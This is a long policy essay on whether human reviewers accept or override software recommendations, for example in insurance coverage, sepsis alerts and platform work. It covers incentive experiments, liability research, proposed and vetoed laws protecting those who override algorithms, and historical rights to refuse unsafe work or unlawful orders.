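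A bonus for solving the problem correctly without the software can remove the gap. It has to equal her effort divided by her chance of being right, which is about 2.4 in this example. An employer would find this amount hard to set, because effort and ability differ between people and between cases.

In the experiment, 180 online participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, software showed them a suggested answer and its confidence level, and they could accept the suggestion or choose an answer themselves. One group received 6p for each correct answer. A second received 3p, plus a static bonus of 3p whenever they solved an image correctly themselves. The third received 3p, plus a dynamic bonus of 6p available only when the software had low confidence. In every group, participants could earn at most £1.80 on top of a fixed fee.

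| Group | Suggestions accepted | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Static bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Dynamic bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer suggestions, but only the dynamic bonus improved accuracy, by one percentage point. It helped more on images that people tend to classify better than the software does, raising accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent.

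The static bonus encouraged gaming, because participants could choose to solve an image themselves, enter the answer the software had already suggested and collect the bonus. The rate of matching answers was 45 per cent in the static group, compared with 17 per cent without a bonus. Some matches were probably honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they had chosen to "solve" images just for the money. An employer who rewarded staff for independent decisions might likewise get more decisions that only look independent.

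The dynamic bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the static bonus. Whether the dynamic bonus is an improvement therefore depends on what happens to unfinished cases. A hospital may prefer fewer, better decisions unless waiting harms patients.

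The results don't transfer easily to ordinary jobs. The researchers knew the right answer for every image, whereas an insurer may never learn whether a patient needed three more days of care. The bonus also depends on the software correctly flagging when it is likely to be wrong. In Allegheny County, for example, the faulty scores came from wrong data, and a confidence rating calculated from the same data might not have revealed the problem.

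The results of laboratory research on overreliance may depend on how researchers pay participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 papers that described the parts of their payment scheme, 41 mentioned only a fixed payment. In such a study, *F* and *R* are close to zero, because participants earn the same whether they are right or wrong. Doctors and judges face much larger consequences for mistakes, so they might check recommendations more carefully than these participants, or follow them more closely to protect themselves.

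### How a recommendation shifts blame

A recommendation can protect the person who follows it, which lowers *F* in the model. This would fit the earlier findings that bail judges released more people when a recommendation supported release, and followed recommendations to detain more often just before an election. But the desire for protection has limits, since the judges in the large bail study still overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

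A person can also take the blame for a system that she barely controls. In a 2019 article of the same name, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

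One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, responded wrongly and stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on their errors. Elish points to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency. Her argument is about how much of the responsibility falls on the pilots compared with the people who designed the system they worked in, and it holds even if the pilots were partly to blame.

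Her evidence consists of case histories, so it can't show how often this happens. The arrangement at naviHealth has some of the same features. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision. The doctor worked from a file that the case manager had prepared around the software's date. The company says that its medical directors make every decision to deny coverage. That may well be true, but it also makes the doctors responsible for a process whose targets and deadlines their managers set.

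If a reviewer expects blame whatever she does, *F* and *R* are both high. When there is no friction, raising both from 10 to 20 leaves the threshold at 0.5, so the extra blame does not make her better at choosing which cases to decline. It mainly gives her a reason to avoid deciding, for instance by passing difficult files to someone else.

### Liability for following and for departing

Legal liability can encourage a doctor to follow software's advice or to reject it, depending on whether the advice is conventional. Courts usually judge treatment by the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this makes ordinary treatment the safest choice for the doctor. Suppose software recommends an unusually high dose because of something specific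 about the patient. If the doctor follows the recommendation and the patient is harmed, she has departed from normal practice, whereas if she gives the usual dose and the patient dies, she can say that most of her colleagues would have done the same.

On this view, doctors will use software to confirm what they already intended and reject its advice when it recommends something new. Many of those refusals will be sensible, because unusual advice is often wrong. But part of the software's benefit comes from recommending something else when the usual treatment is wrong for a particular patient, and doctors would have most reason to refuse those recommendations.

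In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system. They asked 2,000 American adults to read about a case in which the system recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

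When the software recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment was not protected in the same way. Jurors may therefore be more willing to accept unconventional advice from software than Price and colleagues feared, which would weaken the pressure on doctors to refuse needlessly. A doctor who departs from both the software and normal practice still faces the greatest legal risk, even if she has noticed something that neither takes into account.

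In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if software had flagged the abnormality than if the software had also missed it. They were less likely to side with the patient when told how often the software raised false alarms.

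This gives a radiologist good reason to defer to warnings. Suppose software flags 100 scans, of which five show cancer. If she dismisses a flag and is wrong, the patient's lawyer has a record that the software flagged the tumour. If she follows every flag, 95 healthy people may have further scans or biopsies, but few of them will sue. In the model, *R* is much larger than *F*, so she declines a warning only when she is nearly certain it is false. Her caution burdens the patients she calls back and whoever pays for their tests.

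In both experiments, people judged short written cases. Real jurors hear experts on both sides and deliberate together, most claims never reach a jury, and insurance usually pays the damages. But doctors often act on what they believe about liability, so a widespread belief that juries punish overrides could affect care even if it were mistaken. Some legislatures have started to limit how much clinicians can be blamed for how they use software, but such laws can't remove the temptation to make whichever choice looks safer on the record.

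### What balanced incentives would look like

A reviewer's incentives are balanced when her own losses from each kind of mistake are in the same proportion as the harm those mistakes do to others. In the earlier example, following a wrong recommendation did nine times as much harm as declining a right one, so *F* should be nine times *R*. With no friction, her threshold for refusing is then 0.1, the probability of error above which refusing reduces harm. If *F* is 9 and *R* is 1, adding friction of *c* = 1 doubles her threshold to 0.2.

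An employer could reduce the effect of friction by raising *F* and *R* together. With *F* at 90 and *R* at 10, the same friction moves the threshold only to 0.11. But heavy penalties give people reason to hide their mistakes, so it would usually be better to make declining easier.

Removing all personal consequences doesn't work either. If *F* and *R* are both zero, any friction in refusing makes it easier to accept every recommendation. A reviewer who can't be punished but must fill in a long form for each refusal has no selfish reason to refuse. Reviewers need protection from punishment for reasonable mistakes, but somebody also has to notice when they have stopped checking.

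A manager could check a sample of both acceptances and refusals, as managers do under some of the Home Office's rules, and ask whether each decision was reasonable given what the reviewer could have known at the time. Judging only by results would punish the reviewer for bad luck, and would probably make her favour whichever choice produces fewer visible failures. The manager should also assess each decision before seeing the software's recommendation, because he might otherwise treat agreement with it as evidence of good judgement.

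An insurer that wants to shorten unnecessary stays could review some stays that ended on the predicted date as well as some that ran over, and treat an unsafe discharge as seriously as an unnecessary week. If a case manager's patients regularly stay longer than predicted, she may be too generous, her patients may be sicker than average, or the software may be out of date. The insurer can find out which by reading the files. Holding her to within 1 per cent of the prediction would shorten the average stay in all three cases, including the two in which she was right to refuse the predicted date.

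This review costs money, and an insurer that benefits from short stays has little reason to look for unsafe ones unless it also bears some of the harm. Making the organisation liable for predictable failures of its targets and software would give it a reason to look. The Lokken families' claim works partly this way, because it is against the company rather than the case managers or doctors who handled each file.

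## Laws that protect people who override software

An employer that saves money when staff follow its software has little reason to protect those who override it. Lawmakers have so far given these people little protection. The EU has adopted rules to protect reviewers at companies such as Uber, but a US bill on health workers has not become law, and California's governor vetoed a similar one. Any such law must also let employers act when staff are wrong to override the software.

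### Reviewers at labour platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery firms. Their software assigns jobs, rates workers and flags accounts for suspension. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people to oversee these decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override them. It also protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job.

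Suppose software proposes to suspend a courier for late deliveries. A reviewer sees that a restaurant was slow to hand over the food, and he keeps her account open. If his manager disciplines him for rejecting too many suspensions, Article 10 of the EU Platform Work Directive protects him, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act would only ensure that he could reject them.

Article 10 doesn't specify what happens to a reviewer who does the job badly. A platform would presumably argue that someone who reinstates dangerous drivers without reading the complaints is not exercising his function. National laws could settle this, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to incorporate the directive into their laws. Until a country does so, a reviewer there generally can't rely on the article against a private company, because a directive binds governments rather than employers.

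Article 10 also protects only the people whom a platform puts in charge of oversight. It does not cover a nurse who gets recommendations from software all day in the course of nursing.

### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover nurses, among others. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee that handles health and labour. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

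The bill defines overriding as "making a decision contrary to" a system's output, so a nurse who never noticed an alert has not overridden it. The bill covers software that supports decisions by producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, whether it was trained on data or applies clinical guidelines.

The rule also covers people who decide on coverage for health insurers. The case managers and doctors at naviHealth would probably qualify, so the company could not punish them for rejecting the length of stay that nH Predict proposed. But the company could still get around the rule by setting a performance target. It could say it marked a case manager down for missing the target, not for overriding the software, and a court would have to decide whether there was any real difference.

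An employer would need a policy that lets professionals override an output in good time when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The employer would also have to tell staff about the policy and train them in how the system works, where it may be biased, and when and how to override it.

Each employer would also set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members from any union. The committee would meet at least every three months, advise on the policy and report problems. Management would have to review its suggestions but would not have to adopt them. The committee would still help with faults in the software itself, because a nurse who keeps overriding the same bad output could report it there.

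The forbidden reprisals include dismissal, demotion, a more burdensome schedule, a poor performance review, a retaliatory investigation, a lost promotion and the loss of a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital. A general clause covers anything else that leaves the professional materially worse off. The smaller reprisals probably matter more in practice, because managers can usually discourage overrides without firing anyone.

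The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation, or up to $769,870 for a repeat violation. A worker could also sue for up to three times her losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 in damages if the employer retaliated, and a court could reinstate her while the case continued. The employer couldn't use an arbitration clause in her contract to keep the case out of court. These fines and damages are far above the $500 penalty in California's SB 947.

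However, the bill protects only overriding. A nurse whose manager punishes her for following an alert would get no help from its main rule.

### What AB 2575 would have done

California's AB 2575 would have protected both choices. Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced it in February 2026, and legislators amended it nine times before both houses passed it on 31 August.

The amendments removed one of the bill's more useful parts, a requirement that hospitals and clinics give staff a notice saying they were authorised to override the software. That requirement was in the April version, according to the California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of the bill at that stage. By June, the California Legislature's version instead let staff ask for a list of the systems in use and a summary of how each one worked. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking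 site, has no such duty, so a nurse would have had a right to override the software without punishment, but nobody would have had to tell her about it.

The final bill would have stopped an employer from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on" the software's output. Protecting reliance matters because a nurse can also get into trouble for waking a doctor over a false alarm. If the law protected her only when she dismissed an alert, dismissing it would be safer for her even when she was unsure.

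Under the bill, a worker still had to meet the standard of care, stay within her scope of practice, exercise independent judgement and follow the employer's written policies. A hospital could have used that last duty to defeat the protection by adopting a policy of always following the software. The bill therefore excluded from that duty any policy requiring staff to accept an output or not to override it.

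Some protocols would have been hard to classify. For example, a hospital might require a blood test within an hour of every sepsis alert. A nurse who thinks an alert is false could argue that the protocol forces her to accept the output, while the hospital could argue that it only requires her to collect more information. The hospital would have a stronger case if it tied the test to the patient's temperature and heart rate instead of the alert.

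AB 2575 was narrower than the federal bill in two ways. It left out people who decide on insurance coverage, because they don't provide direct patient care. It also covered only AI systems that aid decisions on diagnosis, treatment or timing of care, and it defined AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate an output. An alarm that goes off whenever a patient's temperature passes a fixed limit might not count as AI under that definition, although a nurse needs to be able to override a wrong alarm just as much as a wrong AI recommendation.

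A worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who would have had to investigate and could have ordered temporary relief, issued a citation or gone to court.

### Superseding cause

The other half of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits by patients. In American negligence law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's mistake and the harm, so the defendant is no longer liable. Suppose software wrongly rates a patient as low risk, a nurse accepts the rating and the patient dies. The software company could argue that the nurse should have caught the error and that her failure, rather than the faulty rating, legally caused the death.

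AB 2575 would have barred this argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, including hospitals as well as software companies. They could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame or that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as warning about the system's known limits.

Suppose the family's damages are $1 million, and a jury would put 50 per cent of the fault on the software company, 30 per cent on the hospital and 20 per cent on the nurse. Leaving aside California's detailed rules on dividing damages, the company owes $500,000. If it persuades the court that the nurse's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, it owes nothing. Under AB 2575, the company could have argued that her share should be 40 per cent instead of 20, but it could not have used her failure to override to avoid liability entirely.

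The rule would have extended an existing California law. Since January 2026, AB 316 has stopped companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains. A company therefore can't put all the blame on the software, but it can still try to blame the person who trusted it. This is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

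The bar might not have changed many verdicts. A later event is usually a superseding cause only if it was hard to foresee, and a company that sells software to guide nurses can easily foresee that a nurse will follow it. But a clear rule could have saved families the cost of arguing the point. It could also have given companies more reason to make errors visible, because they could no longer hope to escape liability when a user missed one.

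### The case for and against the bill

National Nurses United, a nurses' union, supported AB 2575 because it would let health workers override unsafe outputs without fear of retaliation and make it harder for developers and hospitals to avoid responsibility. Michelle Gutierrez Vo of the California Nurses Association said employers were bringing AI into work that belongs to nurses and doctors and would deny doing so. Her comment appears in World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which covers a related law and draws on Mercury News reporting. Kaiser Permanente, a large healthcare provider that unions have criticised, told the newspaper that its clinicians make the decisions and AI only supports them.

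There is little good data on how often hospitals punish people for overriding software. A low number of proven cases would not settle the matter, because people deterred by the threat of punishment don't override the software and so are never punished for it. Legislators therefore had to weigh a fear of retaliation against a fear of bad care without good figures for either.

In *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to senators dated 18 August, the California Hospital Association and its allies argued that the bill gave workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision. They said a hospital could face liability for using peer review or discipline to correct a clinician's mistake, and would be left with "no ability to address patient harm" from a bad override. After the veto, the association's page on *AB 2575* still described the bill as a ban on adverse action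 "even when a patient is harmed".

That objection goes too far. Even the June version preserved the duty to meet the standard of care. Legislators amended the bill three more times after the letter, so the final text is a better test of the objection than the letter. Under that text, a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment whether or not she had overridden an alert.

A weaker version of the objection is still valid. Any nurse who faced discipline after an override could have filed a complaint, and the hospital would have had to spend time defending itself even when it was right. Managers might therefore have let some dangerous practice continue. Any law against retaliation has this drawback, including laws that protect people who report fraud or unsafe work.

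### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards without the expertise to do so. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that he considered the "solely based on" test impractical. He also praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to them.

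The bill was designed to avoid the problem of expertise. The Commissioner would have decided why the hospital punished the nurse, while courts and licensing bodies would still have decided whether her care was adequate. An official can often judge motive without medical training. If a hospital says it suspended a nurse for not examining a patient, the official can check whether it also suspended nurses who followed an alert without examining anyone.

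The case would be harder to decide if the nurse had examined the patient and the hospital said she did it badly. A weak clinical reason may be a pretext, but the Commissioner would need to know that it was weak. Legislators could have him consult a nurse or doctor from outside the hospital, which seems a smaller step than abandoning the protection.

The criticism of "solely" is also fair, though it could lead to a stronger law as easily as a weaker one. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse because she overrode an alert and was late twice that month. The hospital could say the override was not its only reason, even if it never dismisses anyone just for being late. The federal bill bans reprisals "because" of an override, and it borrows its burden of proof from a law that protects airline whistleblowers.

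Bihorac notes that the veto message doesn't mention the part of the bill on superseding cause, so Newsom's view of it is unknown. Legislators could reintroduce that part separately, and the Labor Commissioner would have no role in it.

### What California enacted instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed several other AI bills that unions wanted. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) reports that he signed seven of nine such bills and that both vetoes affected health workers. One of the new laws, AB 1979, also concerns clinical judgement and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

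California hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). They also may not let AI independently perform tasks that require a licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in those tasks.

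A hospital that disciplined nurses for every override would struggle to claim it had taken reasonable steps. But a suspended nurse would have trouble using this argument. Sheppard describes enforcement through the medical boards, which can act against doctors who break the law, and through licensing boards, which can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Neither form of enforcement would get her job back, but the law could still help her indirectly, for instance if her union cites it in a grievance.

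The hospital association and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, were neutral on AB 1979, World Journal reports. The doctors' group had opposed earlier drafts until the bill's author, Mia Bonta, narrowed them. A spokesman for the hospitals said that clinicians should keep the final say over patient care. Hospitals therefore accept that a nurse may override software, but they opposed a bill that would have limited what they could do to her afterwards. A nurse who expects trouble might not use the permission in AB 1979.

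### A nurse who is wrong about sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delaying treatment can be fatal. Suppose an AI system flags a patient at 2 a.m. for possible sepsis. The nurse examines him, finds no fever, and decides his fast heartbeat comes from pain after surgery. She records this, overrides the alert and doesn't call a doctor. By morning he is in intensive care with sepsis, and the hospital suspends her.

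| Text | May the hospital suspend her just for overriding? | May it act on poor care? | Where could she complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Does not cover her | Does not cover her | Nowhere under the directive |
| Right to Override Act (bill) | No, if she followed the required policy | Probably, but the bill is not explicit | Labor Department or federal court |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | No | Yes | Labor Commissioner |
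| AB 1979 (in force from 2027) | No express ban | Yes | No complaint route for retaliation |

Under the Right to Override Act, her protection depends on her judgement at the time of the override, so she would keep it even though the patient had sepsis. If she had never gone to his bedside, the hospital could presumably discipline her for not examining him. But the bill doesn't explicitly list the duties that remain, as AB 2575 does, so she and the hospital might argue about whether it was punishing the override or the missing examination.

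Under AB 2575, the hospital would have needed a reason other than the override to suspend her. It might have found one if, for example, a competent nurse would have repeated his blood pressure reading after an hour and she had not. If she had done everything a competent nurse would do and was still wrong, it could not have suspended her. AB 2575's rule on superseding cause would not have applied, because the software was right and she overrode it. That rule would have mattered if the software had missed the sepsis and she had trusted it.

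None of these texts protects a professional who overrides software from a patient's malpractice claim. The Right to Override Act states that the professional can still face one, and AB 2575 left such claims to the courts. In November 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws that shield doctors from liability when they decline an AI tool's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

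Such broad protection would be hard to justify. Protecting doctors from their employers stops a hospital from punishing disagreement, but protecting them from patients' claims could leave an injured person to pay for a careless decision. If doctors were liable for following bad advice but not for carelessly rejecting good advice, they would also have a reason to reject too much advice. The association's other proposal, that vendors should pay when a defective product harms a patient, more directly addresses the worry that doctors will be blamed for the software's faults.

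### Protecting refusals while reviewing competence

A hospital can review a nurse's competence without punishing her for disagreeing with software, but it can't learn much from one bad shift. Suppose the system sends her 100 sepsis alerts in a year, and ten of those patients have sepsis. She overrides 80 alerts and misses one case. If she had overridden 80 alerts at random, she would have missed eight cases on average. Her record suggests that she is good at telling false alarms from real ones, but the hospital may notice only the patient she missed, who ended up in intensive care.

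Another nurse also overrides 80 alerts but misses seven cases. She does little better than chance and needs training or closer supervision. Both nurses have the same override rate, so the hospital can tell them apart only by linking each nurse's overrides to what happened to her patients.

The Right to Override Act would make this difficult. It would require an employer's policy to prohibit sharing data on a particular professional's overrides, or on a group small enough to identify that person. The bill makes exceptions for informing patients and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a breach of the law, but these do not clearly cover a hospital's internal review. It also lets employers review how well the software performs, but that is different from reviewing how well a nurse uses it. The ban's effect depends largely on what counts as "sharing". If a manager may look at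 the data but not pass it on, the ban protects the nurse less and obstructs review less.

The Polish counsellors' fear of trouble over their overrides suggests that there is a good reason for the ban. Posting a ranking of who overrode most would probably reduce both justified and unjustified overrides on a ward. But hiding the data completely also takes away the first nurse's best defence, that she was right 79 times out of 80.

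A better rule would limit who sees the data and what they may do with it. A senior nurse from another ward, instead of the manager, could check a sample of each nurse's decisions, including alerts she followed. The ward manager would hear only about poor care, not about how often a nurse disagreed with the software. This would take staff time, and colleagues may be too lenient with one another, so a hospital would need to compare reviewers' judgements from time to time.

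The law also has to deal with the weeks before anyone knows whether the nurse was careless. The federal bill would let a court reinstate her during the case, and the Labor Commissioner could have ordered temporary relief under AB 2575. Such orders would keep a long suspension from punishing a competent nurse before she wins, but would put patients at risk if she is not competent. The hospital could keep her on full pay and have a colleague check her decisions until the review ends. The federal bill should explicitly allow this, because its broad definition of adverse action might otherwise include it.

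## Refusing unsafe work and unlawful orders

Workers could refuse dangerous tasks and officials could refuse illegal orders long before anyone proposed a right to override software. The rules for these refusals had to specify how sure someone must be before refusing, who decides whether they were right, what happens to the work in the meantime, and who is responsible if the objection fails.

### The screen at the Whirlpool plant

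In 1974, overhead conveyors carried appliance parts through a Whirlpool factory in Marion, Ohio. A wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught any parts that fell. Maintenance workers cleared the screen each week, usually standing on its iron frames but sometimes on the mesh. Several had fallen partly through, and one had fallen to the factory floor and survived. The company began to install stronger mesh, but on 28 June a worker fell to his death through a section it had not yet replaced.

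Whirlpool then banned workers from stepping on the screen or its frames. Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe and showed their foreman which areas needed repair. Dissatisfied with the response, they asked the plant's safety director how to contact the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. He told them they "had better stop and think", but gave them the contact details, and Deemer called OSHA the same day.

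The next night, their foreman walked on some of the frames and told the two men to do their usual work on a section of old mesh, apparently against the company's ban. They refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act prohibits employers from punishing workers who use their rights under it, but it does not explicitly include a right to refuse work. The Secretary of Labor added one by regulation (29 CFR 1977.12) and later sued Whirlpool. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation.

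Workers generally have no right to walk off the job over safety, and should ask the employer to remove the hazard or ask OSHA to inspect it. The regulation makes an exception only for a worker who has to choose between not doing a task and risking serious injury or death. The worker must refuse in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position would also have to conclude that the danger was real and that there was too little time for normal enforcement. Where possible, the worker must already have asked the employer to correct the problem. OSHA adds in its summary that the worker must have had no reasonable, safe alternative assignment.

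Deemer and Cornwell had an unusually strong case because a colleague had died on the same screen 12 days earlier. But the regulation also protects a worker who reasonably thought the screen would break, even if it would have held.

### What the refusal cost

The Supreme Court ruled more than five years after the refusal. It found that the reprimands were discrimination, but still left the trial court to decide whether the men should get their six hours' pay.

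Normal enforcement was also slow. OSHA had cited Whirlpool for the fatal accident and proposed a $600 penalty. Nearly five years later, a review commission upheld the citation and gave the company six months to correct the hazard. Whirlpool challenged that decision too.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulation partly because the rights it gave workers were so narrow. While debating the Act, Congress had rejected a "strike with pay" provision and a power for officials to shut down dangerous workplaces. The Court distinguished the regulation from both because it did not require employers to pay workers who refused, and it did not let workers order repairs or clear others from the area. The justices also noted that a worker who relied on the regulation could lose his job if a court later found that he had acted unreasonably or in bad faith. A worker therefore has to decide during a shift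 whether to refuse, without knowing how a court will judge that decision years later.

### Ontario's procedure

The Canadian province of Ontario settles the dispute while the worker is still at the workplace. Section 43 of its Occupational Health and Safety Act sets a lower threshold than the American regulation. A worker can refuse if he has reason to believe that equipment, the condition of the workplace or workplace violence is likely to endanger him. He does not have to fear death or serious injury, and for equipment the danger can be to another worker. The Government of Ontario's guide *The right to refuse work* describes a two-stage procedure.

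The worker first tells his supervisor that he is refusing and why. The supervisor must investigate immediately, with the worker and a safety representative present. The representative may be a member of the workplace's safety committee or a colleague chosen by the workers or their union. The worker waits in a safe place near his workstation, and the labour ministry considers him entitled to his pay during this stage.

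If the supervisor's answer doesn't satisfy the worker, he can keep refusing, but he now needs "reasonable grounds" to believe that the danger remains. Someone must then notify a ministry inspector, who investigates, consults both sides and gives a written decision. If the inspector finds no likely danger, the worker is expected to go back to work. Otherwise the inspector will typically order the employer to fix the hazard.

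While waiting for the inspector, the employer can give the worker another reasonable task and ask a colleague to do the refused one. But the colleague must be told, in front of a worker representative, that someone has refused the work and why. The colleague has the same right to refuse.

Under these rules, Deemer and Cornwell would have waited near the screen while the foreman looked at it with them and a representative. If he still thought it was safe, they could have insisted on an inspector. Before sending someone else onto the mesh that night, the foreman would have had to tell that person that Deemer and Cornwell had refused.

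Ontario's procedure has gaps too. The guide states that workers are paid during the first stage but contains no comparable assurance about the refusing worker's pay in the second. Under the Act, police officers, firefighters, prison staff and many healthcare workers also can't refuse work if the danger is a normal part of the job or if refusing would directly endanger someone else. A nurse therefore can't rely on section 43 to leave an infectious patient without urgent care.

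Stopping a whole dangerous operation, rather than refusing one's own part in it, usually takes two certified members of the safety committee, one for the workers and one for the employer. An employer who thinks a member used this power recklessly or in bad faith can complain to the province's labour relations board, which can remove the member's certification. Requiring more agreement seems sensible when one decision stops work for everybody. A reviewer who doubts one software result is likewise in a different position from someone who wants to switch the system off.

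### Illegal orders in the US civil service

American civil servants who received a doubtful order traditionally had to "obey first, grieve later", in the words of a 2017 report by the U.S. House of Representatives. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 changed this by prohibiting agencies from punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require her to break the law (now 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D)).

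The legal protection for US federal employees who refuse to break the law was narrower than many people had assumed. Timothy Rainey, who oversaw a contractor for the State Department, refused an order to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. He believed the order would violate federal purchasing regulations, and he alleged that the department took away his duties because he refused. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against him because it interpreted "law" to mean only statutes. Congress responded the next year by passing the Follow the Rules Act, which extended the protection to orders that would violate a rule or regulation.

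An employee who is reasonably mistaken may still be at risk. In *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), its report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote that employees should also be protected when they "reasonably" believe an order is illegal. But Congress did not include that wording in the provision, which covers an order that "would require" a violation, and an agency can argue that the violation must be real. The appeals court had already taken a strict view in *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense*, where an employee refused to answer questions in an investigation that he considered illegal. The judges noted that he had not let the investigator ask any substantive questions, and called his view an "unsupported subjective belief".

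There is a case for being stricter here than with unsafe work. A worker who wrongly refuses to climb onto a screen delays some cleaning, whereas officials who wrongly refuse orders can block policies that voters chose. Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, told reporters that disagreement was acceptable but that an organisation can't function if people refuse its lawful orders, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). Few people would dispute this for clearly lawful orders, but an official usually has to respond before anyone independent has decided whether the order is lawful.

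Gotbaum and O'Keefe argue in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (2026) that most federal employees have never heard of the legal protection for refusing unlawful orders. They describe Social Security staff who feared dismissal and so kept giving the Department of Government Efficiency access to records after a court had prohibited it. The article gives no survey figures on how many employees know the law, and staff who did know it might have doubted that it would save their jobs.

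The protection also depends on who enforces it. Normally an employee can take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, which is separate from her agency. In February 2026, OPM finalised rules for a new category of career posts that influence policy, called Schedule Policy/Career. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that section 2302's protections expressly exclude such posts. At that point the President still had to place individual posts in the category by executive order, and unions were challenging it in court.

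OPM (2026) says that retaliation against Schedule Policy/Career employees remains prohibited and that each agency enforces the ban itself. Its model policy, *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Employees* (2026), confirms that these employees can't seek corrective action from the Special Counsel. An official in one of these posts who refuses an illegal order would have to ask the agency that gave the order to protect her from retaliation.

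### The German duty to object

German civil servants have a duty to question an order they think is unlawful, a procedure called remonstration, but after objecting they usually have to carry it out. Section 36 of the Beamtenstatusgesetz, the law on the status of state and local officials, makes these officials personally responsible for the legality of what they do. Section 63 of the parallel federal law does the same for federal officials.

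An official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell her immediate superior without delay. If he maintains the order and she still has doubts, she must go to the next superior up. If that superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for its legality. She can ask for the confirmation in writing. The research service of the German parliament, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, stresses that responsibility moves to the superior only after both steps, so an official who objects only to her immediate superior and then carries out the order remains responsible.

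Even after a superior confirms an order, an official must refuse it if carrying it out would violate human dignity, or if she can recognise that it would be a criminal or regulatory offence. In an emergency with no time to consult the higher superior, she may have to carry out the order at once. She is then relieved of responsibility as if it had been confirmed, and the same limits apply.

Remonstration protects the official and makes the agency check its own orders. An objection goes in the case file, not the official's personnel file, so few people learn about it. The research service thinks this probably makes officials more willing to object.

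It also makes the procedure hard to evaluate. In 2010, a member of Brandenburg's state parliament asked how many officials had objected to orders between 2003 and 2008, and how often the order was then dropped. In a reply published by the Landtag Brandenburg, the state government said it did not know, because officials could object orally or in writing and nobody collected the cases centrally. It had counted 319 disciplinary proceedings, with some departments' figures missing, but did not know how many of the officials involved had objected to an order beforehand. It therefore could not tell whether objectors were more likely to face discipline.

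An agency could fix this without naming anyone. The parliamentary research service concluded that merely counting objections would not touch officials' right to privacy.

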